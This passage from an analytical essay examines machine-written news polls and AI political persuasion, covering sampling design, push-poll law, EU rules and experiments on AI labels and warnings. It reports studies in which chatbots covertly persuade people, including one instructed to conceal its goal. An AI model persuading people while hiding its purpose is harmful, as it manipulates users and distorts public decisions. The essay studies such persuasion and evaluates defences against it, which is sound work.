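Human participants can also get a chatbot to write their answers. According to *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45 per cent of participants in a pilot on Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Doing so does not prove that they used AI. The problem is probably smaller for questions with a few fixed options.

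The method of recruitment offers more protection against AI respondents than any test. An opt-in panel lets people sign up to take surveys for money. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026) estimates that someone with five AI accounts could earn $30,000 a month from such panels, but only about $22 from Pew's own panel, which it recruits by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. An experiment on a local tax could likewise invite residents by post. That would cost more per person, and detecting small effects already requires large samples.

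### Spillover between readers

Random assignment determines which readers see a poll on the website, but it doesn't stop them from influencing each other. A resident who sees the loaded poll may mention the council's "mismanagement" to a neighbour who saw no poll, or repeat the accusation in the comments below the article. The group with no poll is then partly influenced too, so the measured difference is too small. If a fifth of the effect spreads to that group, a true effect of 0.05 SD will be measured as 0.04 SD.

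Researchers could reduce this problem by giving whole towns the same version. But people in one town resemble each other and read the same local news, so each extra person adds less information. The required sample grows accordingly:

people needed = people needed with individual assignment × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of people surveyed in each town and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between towns. With 200 people per town and a ρ of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 3. An experiment that needed 2,600 people per group would then need about 7,800 per group, spread over 39 towns.

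Researchers could also measure the spillover by varying the share of readers who see the poll. If the site showed the loaded poll to 80 per cent of readers in some towns and 20 per cent in others, researchers could compare the beliefs of people who saw no poll in each group of towns. A difference would be evidence that the influence had spread.

### Platform logs and randomised display

A news site could run such an experiment far more cheaply than a university because it already has the readers and the software that selects which poll to show. If it assigned versions at random and showed no poll to a fixed share of readers, it could reach 13,600 people per group with a few popular articles. Many sites already compare wordings to see which attracts more clicks, so they would mainly need to add the group with no poll and a later survey.

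Logs could record the exact wording shown to each reader, how long it stayed on the screen, whether the reader voted and which articles they opened next. Without such a record, questions written separately for each reader are hard to audit. Velez and colleagues discovered from chat logs that many of their participants had never encountered the persuasion, which they could not have learned reliably from participants' memories.

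The logs need the random assignment to be useful, because people who scroll down to a poll are probably more interested in the subject than people who stop after the headline. It is safer to compare everyone assigned to each version and then adjust for exposure:

effect on those who saw the poll = effect on everyone assigned ÷ share who saw it

If the average effect across all readers is 0.03 SD and 60 per cent of them scrolled far enough to see the poll, the average effect on those who saw it is 0.05 SD (0.03 divided by 0.6). This assumes that the poll had no effect on the other 40 per cent. The same division widens the margin of error, so 0.02 SD becomes 0.033 SD.

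To measure beliefs, the site would still have to survey a random sample of readers from each group, because clicks and reading times don't measure what people believe. A reader who lingers over the loaded poll may be persuaded, angry or distracted. Even with a survey, those who agreed to answer might be unusually interested in the subject.

### From a small average effect to a large audience

A small effect on each person can add up across a large audience, but the uncertainty grows too. On the yes-or-no version of the basic income question, covert persuasion shifted support by 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. For a million voters, the best estimate would be 10,000 changed votes, with an interval from 16,000 in the wrong direction to 37,000 in the intended one. Reporting only the best estimate would be misleading.

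Researchers should measure the audience by counting people rather than page views. A poll shown 10,000 times a day for a month gets about 300,000 views, but most of them may come from the same regular readers. Researchers also cannot add up the effects of repeated exposures, because people in the field experiment who had a greater number of persuasive conversations did not change their views more. An effect measured on the first day will overstate the total if it fades before the council votes. Effects can also cancel out if a site's polls lean one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday.

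The measured effect may not apply to the wider audience. Velez and colleagues paid volunteers to hold at least ten conversations a week with their chatbot, and most people don't come across polls that way. Before multiplying the effect by the size of the audience, researchers should check whether it differs between frequent and occasional readers, and between people who knew about the tax and people who did not.

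Effects on how people perceive public opinion do not grow with the audience in the same way. A misleading vote total can affect the decision on the road tax if it convinces a few councillors, however many residents see it. Averages across thousands of readers would not show that influence. Researchers would have to survey the councillors, and the experiment would need to cover many towns because each council has so few members.

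## Rules, disclosure and editorial checks

Publishers and lawmakers have to decide how to treat machine-written questions before anyone has run such experiments. Professional associations and legislators wrote most existing rules for pollsters, campaigns and advertisers, so whether a rule covers the loaded tax poll tends to depend on who published the poll and why, and seldom on its wording.

### Professional codes

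AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, amended its code in June 2026. In a summary for the members' vote, AAPOR (2026) gave the growing use of AI as a main reason. AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) forbids members to sell, raise funds or campaign politically "under the guise of conducting research". Members who publish results must disclose the exact wording of the questions, any earlier material likely to influence the answers, and any instructions they gave a chatbot.

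The AAPOR code applies to the systematic collection and analysis of information about people's attitudes and behaviour. An article poll arguably fits this definition if the site analyses the votes. But the site's owner may not belong to AAPOR, which expects non-members to follow its rules but cannot require them to. A knowledge quiz falls outside the definition if the site uses the answers only to give readers a score. A suggested question also falls outside it, because the reader is asking the question and the site is not measuring an opinion. A site that published its most-clicked questions as a guide to public concerns would come closer to meeting the definition.

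Even AAPOR members might not have to disclose that a language model wrote a questionnaire. The code requires them to disclose the use of AI in "data collection or data processing", and AAPOR's examples include interviewing, cleaning data and coding answers, but not writing questions. The code also reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people, so a study with machine-written questions can still be called a poll if people answer them.

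The Insights Association, an American trade body for market researchers, has a broader rule on AI. Its *Code of Standards and Ethics for Market Research & Data Analytics* (2026) requires members to disclose which AI tools they use and for what purpose, which seems to include using AI to draft questions. It also calls for human judgement throughout a system's use, so a member could hardly justify publishing automatic polls that nobody oversees.

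Members must keep research separate from "non-research activity", which the code defines as action directed at someone with the intent to change their attitudes or behaviour. This definition would cover a campaign's loaded poll, but not a poll slanted by software optimising for clicks. The strongest penalty is public expulsion, which can't affect a news site that never joined. The international code of ESOMAR, another research association, also applies to people who use self-service platforms, but only when they are doing research.

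### New Hampshire's push-poll law

American states can fine people even if they belong to no association. In *Push Polling*, Fox (1997) argued that push pollsters should have to name themselves and their clients, as many states already required for printed and broadcast political advertisements. Voters could then judge an accusation by its source. New Hampshire passed a law of this kind in 1998 after residents complained, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Advisory Opinion Request from Greenberg Quinlan Rosner Research, Inc* (2012).

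The original law applied to telephone calls made for or against a candidate if the questions conveyed something about an opposing candidate's character, status or record and voters were likely to mistake the call for an independent poll. These callers had to say which candidate they were working for.

New Hampshire's best-known push-polling cases date from the 2010 elections, and in both the firm paid about $38 for each call it was accused over. Research Live's *Mountain West Research Centre fined $20,000 over push polling* reports a settlement over calls to 529 households for a Senate candidate. Legal Newsline's *Settlement reached in New Hampshire's push poll case* reports that OnMessage, a political consultancy, paid $15,000 over a script used in 400 calls.

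A third case, against the campaign committee of Congressman Charles Bass, failed. In *New Hampshire Attorney General v. Bass Victory Committee* (Conboy, 2014), the state's supreme court ruled that federal law prevents New Hampshire from imposing this disclosure on federal candidates and their committees. All three cases concerned races for Congress, so the state probably could not bring similar ones today.

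The legislature narrowed the definition of push-polling in 2014 by exempting genuine research and setting minimum numbers of calls. It then widened the definition from January 2025 to cover any medium, including the internet. The table applies the current conditions, from the New Hampshire General Court's *Definitions*, to three invented items that mention a bribery accusation against a candidate in a town election. An item must meet every condition to count as push-polling.

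| Condition | Article poll | Quiz | Suggested question |
|---|---|---|---|
| For or against a candidate or ballot measure | No, if the site only wants clicks | No, if the site only wants clicks | Only if a campaign is behind it |
| Asks questions that convey information about an opposing candidate | Probably | Probably | Doubtful, because the reader asks |
| Looks like an independent survey | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely |
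| More than 500 communications of under two minutes each | Yes, at 10,000 displays a day | Yes, with enough readers | Yes, with enough readers |
| Not genuine research | Yes, if its purpose is to sell advertising | Yes | Yes |

The article poll falls outside the law mainly because its publisher is not campaigning. The loaded tax poll would also fail the second condition because it mentions no candidate. The legislature added ballot measures to the first condition but left the second unchanged, so the law seems not to cover even a campaign's push poll about a tax referendum if the poll names no candidate.

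The Insights Association describes push polls as calls of one or two minutes, which also leaves out the much longer ones that AI interviewers make affordable.

A recent complaint from Alabama involves a longer survey, though there is no evidence that AI wrote it. Alabama Politics' *Karlapalem Campaign Files Formal Complaint Over Deceptive “Push Poll” Targeting HD4 Voters* (2026) carries a candidate's allegation that someone called "Lucy" texted voters a link to 24 questions. The campaign also alleges that the survey began neutrally and then turned to campaign-style praise. In New Hampshire, such a survey would probably take too long to count as push-polling, whatever its purpose.

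The required disclosure does not yet fit the wider definition either. New Hampshire General Court's *Identification Required* still requires push pollsters to say that "the telephone call" is a paid political advertisement, so it is unclear what a web poll would have to display.

New Hampshire General Court's *An Act relative to electioneering by public employees* (2026), approved in July, extends the definition of electioneering to surveys whose questions or format "clearly indicate a preference" for a candidate, or for a policy at issue in an election. If the road tax were an election issue, council staff could face a penalty for publishing the loaded poll but probably not the neutral version, while a news site could publish either.

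### European rules

The European Union's regulation on political advertising, fully applicable since October 2025, covers messages from political actors and messages that are both likely and designed to influence a vote or the making of laws, including local ones. Unpaid editorial content is generally exempt. Political advertisements must carry a label and name their sponsor (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*).

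Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note became applicable on 2 August 2026, makes providers tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. It also requires a label on AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Article 5, applicable since February 2025, bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive AI techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

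| EU rule | Article poll | Quiz | Suggested question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political advertising | Only if it is paid for or comes from a political actor | Only if it is paid for or comes from a political actor | Perhaps, if a campaign pays for it |
| Notice of interaction with AI | Probably not, as readers see finished text | Probably not | Yes, for the chatbot that replies |
| Label on published AI text | Unclear, as a poll asks more than it informs | More likely, as a quiz teaches facts | Unclear |
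| Ban on manipulation | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

These are interpretations of the definitions, not court rulings. The last entry in the first row is uncertain because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the advertising regulation does not cover AI chatbots. A campaign group that paid a European news site to run the loaded tax poll would probably have to label it and name itself, even though the tax is a local matter. No such duty would apply if the site's own software produced the same poll.

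The ban on manipulation has a much higher threshold. A slanted poll may influence readers without deliberate deception, and a small shift in opinion about a road tax is hard to call significant harm. The ban would be more relevant to an AI interviewer that hid its purpose while persuading people to do something dangerous.

### An AI label and a disclosure of purpose

In late July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether telling people about an AI system reduces its influence. They had 1,500 British adults discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. They told everyone that the chatbot represented a campaign promoting the policy. The first of three randomly assigned groups saw no label. The second saw an "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. The third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it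 would argue, its method and an order to conceal its goal.

| What people saw | Rise in support for the policy, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| Label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

After statistical adjustment, the first two groups differed by 0.06 points, and the researchers could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Disclosing the purpose and instructions reduced the shift by 6.8 points (95 per cent interval 4.4 to 9.3), or about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with the label alone.

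A label identifying the chatbot as AI was therefore no substitute for disclosing its purpose. Of those who saw the label, 98 per cent remembered it, but it told them almost nothing new, because at least 98 per cent of every group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. Naming a campaign was apparently not enough protection either, because support rose by 12.6 points among people who knew a campaign was behind the chatbot. The experiment had no group without that information, so it cannot show how much the information helped.

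Readers of article polls, by contrast, often do not know that software wrote the question, and some Microsoft Start readers blamed The Guardian's journalists. A label could correct that mistake and, judging by the fishbowl experiment, might weaken innuendo. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their results do not show whether labels work on content whose origin is unclear.

A general warning may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a persuasive chatbot, some participants read a short text explaining that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, can be "prompted" to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue.

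| Experiment | Type of warning | Reduction in the chatbot's influence, in points out of 100 (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Housing policy, 1,992 people | General | 1.8 (0.7 to 2.9) |
| Fifteen political topics, 1,216 people | General | 3.2 (0.0 to 6.5) |
| Fifteen political topics, 1,216 people | General, plus the side the chatbot would argue | 3.5 (0.1 to 6.9) |

Combining the results, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48 per cent (37 to 60), but that figure depends on how they averaged the studies. In points, the combined reduction was 2.1, about a quarter of the average shift of 8.4 points among people who saw no warning. The warnings clearly helped, but the 48 per cent estimate is less certain than its narrow interval suggests.

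In the second experiment, telling people which side the chatbot would take added no detectable benefit to a general warning. The general warning may have already made people suspicious, or the groups may have been too small to reveal a difference. The earlier experiments on slanted autocomplete showed that warnings do not always work. None of this research tested warnings on polls, where there may be much less influence to remove.

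### Checks for publishers

A publisher can act without waiting for a law. The table lists six checks, the problem each one addresses and its main cost.

| Check | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic polls on deaths, crimes and other sensitive stories | Making facts under investigation look like matters of opinion, and causing distress | Lost polls, including some harmless ones |
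| Review before publication | False presuppositions, innuendo and missing options | Staff time and delay |
| A "Don't know" option | Opinions formed on the spot, and a public that looks too certain | Less striking results |
| Visible authorship and purpose | The assumption that a journalist had grounds for asking | Space on the page, and perhaps some readers' trust |
| A public archive of questions | Slant across many polls, and accusations that nobody can trace | Record-keeping and more complaints |
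| The publisher's consent | Readers blaming a newsroom for another company's poll | Negotiation, and fewer sites for the software company |

Suppose a site publishes 200 articles a day, each with a poll, and 20 of them are about deaths, crimes or similar subjects. A filter that recognises 95 per cent of these will let one poll through each day. If it also wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the other 180, the site loses nine harmless polls. An editor who spent a minute checking each of the remaining 172 polls would need just under three hours a day. If no editor has that much time, the site could publish fewer polls.

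The editor has to compare each question with its article, because a question can be grammatical and relevant but still make an accusation the article doesn't support. Reviewing polls one at a time will not catch a bias in the choice of topics. To keep clicks from determining which wording is shown most, the site would also have to show each wording a fixed share of the time, which would somewhat reduce its clicks.

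A note on authorship should include more than "AI-generated". It could read: "Software wrote this question from the article. We run polls to encourage comments, and the votes do not represent the town." The first sentence addresses innuendo. The second discloses the poll's purpose and reduces the risk that a councillor will mistake the result for public opinion. Nobody has tested such a note on a poll, but it would cost very little to try.

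The archive could follow the model of AAPOR's disclosure rules, with each entry giving the exact question and options, the article it accompanied, the instructions to the model, the dates and the number of votes. If entries also showed how many times each question was displayed, outsiders could detect whether questions were selected by the clicks they received. An archive can also keep a false accusation in circulation, so the publisher should attach any correction to the question. AAPOR requires researchers to correct published errors in a place as similar as possible to the original, which for a poll would mean the same page.

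A publisher's consent matters when another company places polls on its journalism. A newsroom could, for example, accept polls on sports stories but refuse them on court reports. Consent does not directly protect readers, because a publisher that wants more clicks may agree to loaded questions.

### Objections to regulation

In the United States, the constitution protects political speech, including questions. In 1995 the Supreme Court overturned a fine on an Ohio woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a proposed school tax. A ban on loaded questions about a road tax would face similar objections, and officials would have to decide which wording was neutral. Disclosure rules are more likely to survive a legal challenge. In 2010 the court upheld a requirement that certain political broadcasts name their sponsor. A law that made newsrooms explain or archive their questions would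 raise further concerns about press freedom.

A badly drawn rule can also harm honest researchers. Research Live's *Bass push poll case dismissed in New Hampshire* says the state's original definition also covered legitimate message tests. Campaigns & Elections' *New Hampshire crackdown could cost polling firms* reports that some pollsters became anxious about working there, and that OnMessage settled but denied wrongdoing. The Bass committee faced a possible fine of $400,000, according to Campaigns & Elections' *MRA and AAPC come to the aid of ex-Rep. Bass*.

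Naming a sponsor before the first question can also bias the answers, so AAPOR requires researchers to reveal the name only with the results. New Hampshire's exemption for message testing largely solves the problem, but it creates a loophole for anyone who can disguise persuasion as research. To close it, investigators would need evidence of how the campaign chose its sample and used the answers.

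The strongest reason for caution is that nobody has shown that machine-written polls have a large effect on opinion. The closest field experiment, which tested covert persuasion by a chatbot, found a shift of only 0.034 standard deviations (SD). If disclosure halved an effect of that size, it would reduce the average reader's shift by 0.017 SD. A publisher fined at the rate of the New Hampshire settlements would owe about $380,000 for 10,000 displays in one day, which is far out of proportion to the harm shown so far.

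Disclosure can also weaken persuasion that serves the public. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties once they knew the chatbot's instructions. A health agency using a chatbot to encourage vaccination might meet the same reaction, but it could avoid some of it by not telling the chatbot to hide its purpose. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI after their warning, but they did not test the warning on accurate health advice.

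The case for editorial checks depends less on the questions having large effects. The poll about Lilie James's death caused offence whether or not it changed beliefs, and a self-selected vote can mislead a councillor even if it persuades no readers. Publishers can easily add a "Don't know" button or an honest note about authorship, and remove it if it proves useless. A legal penalty is harder to reverse and needs better evidence that the questions do serious harm.
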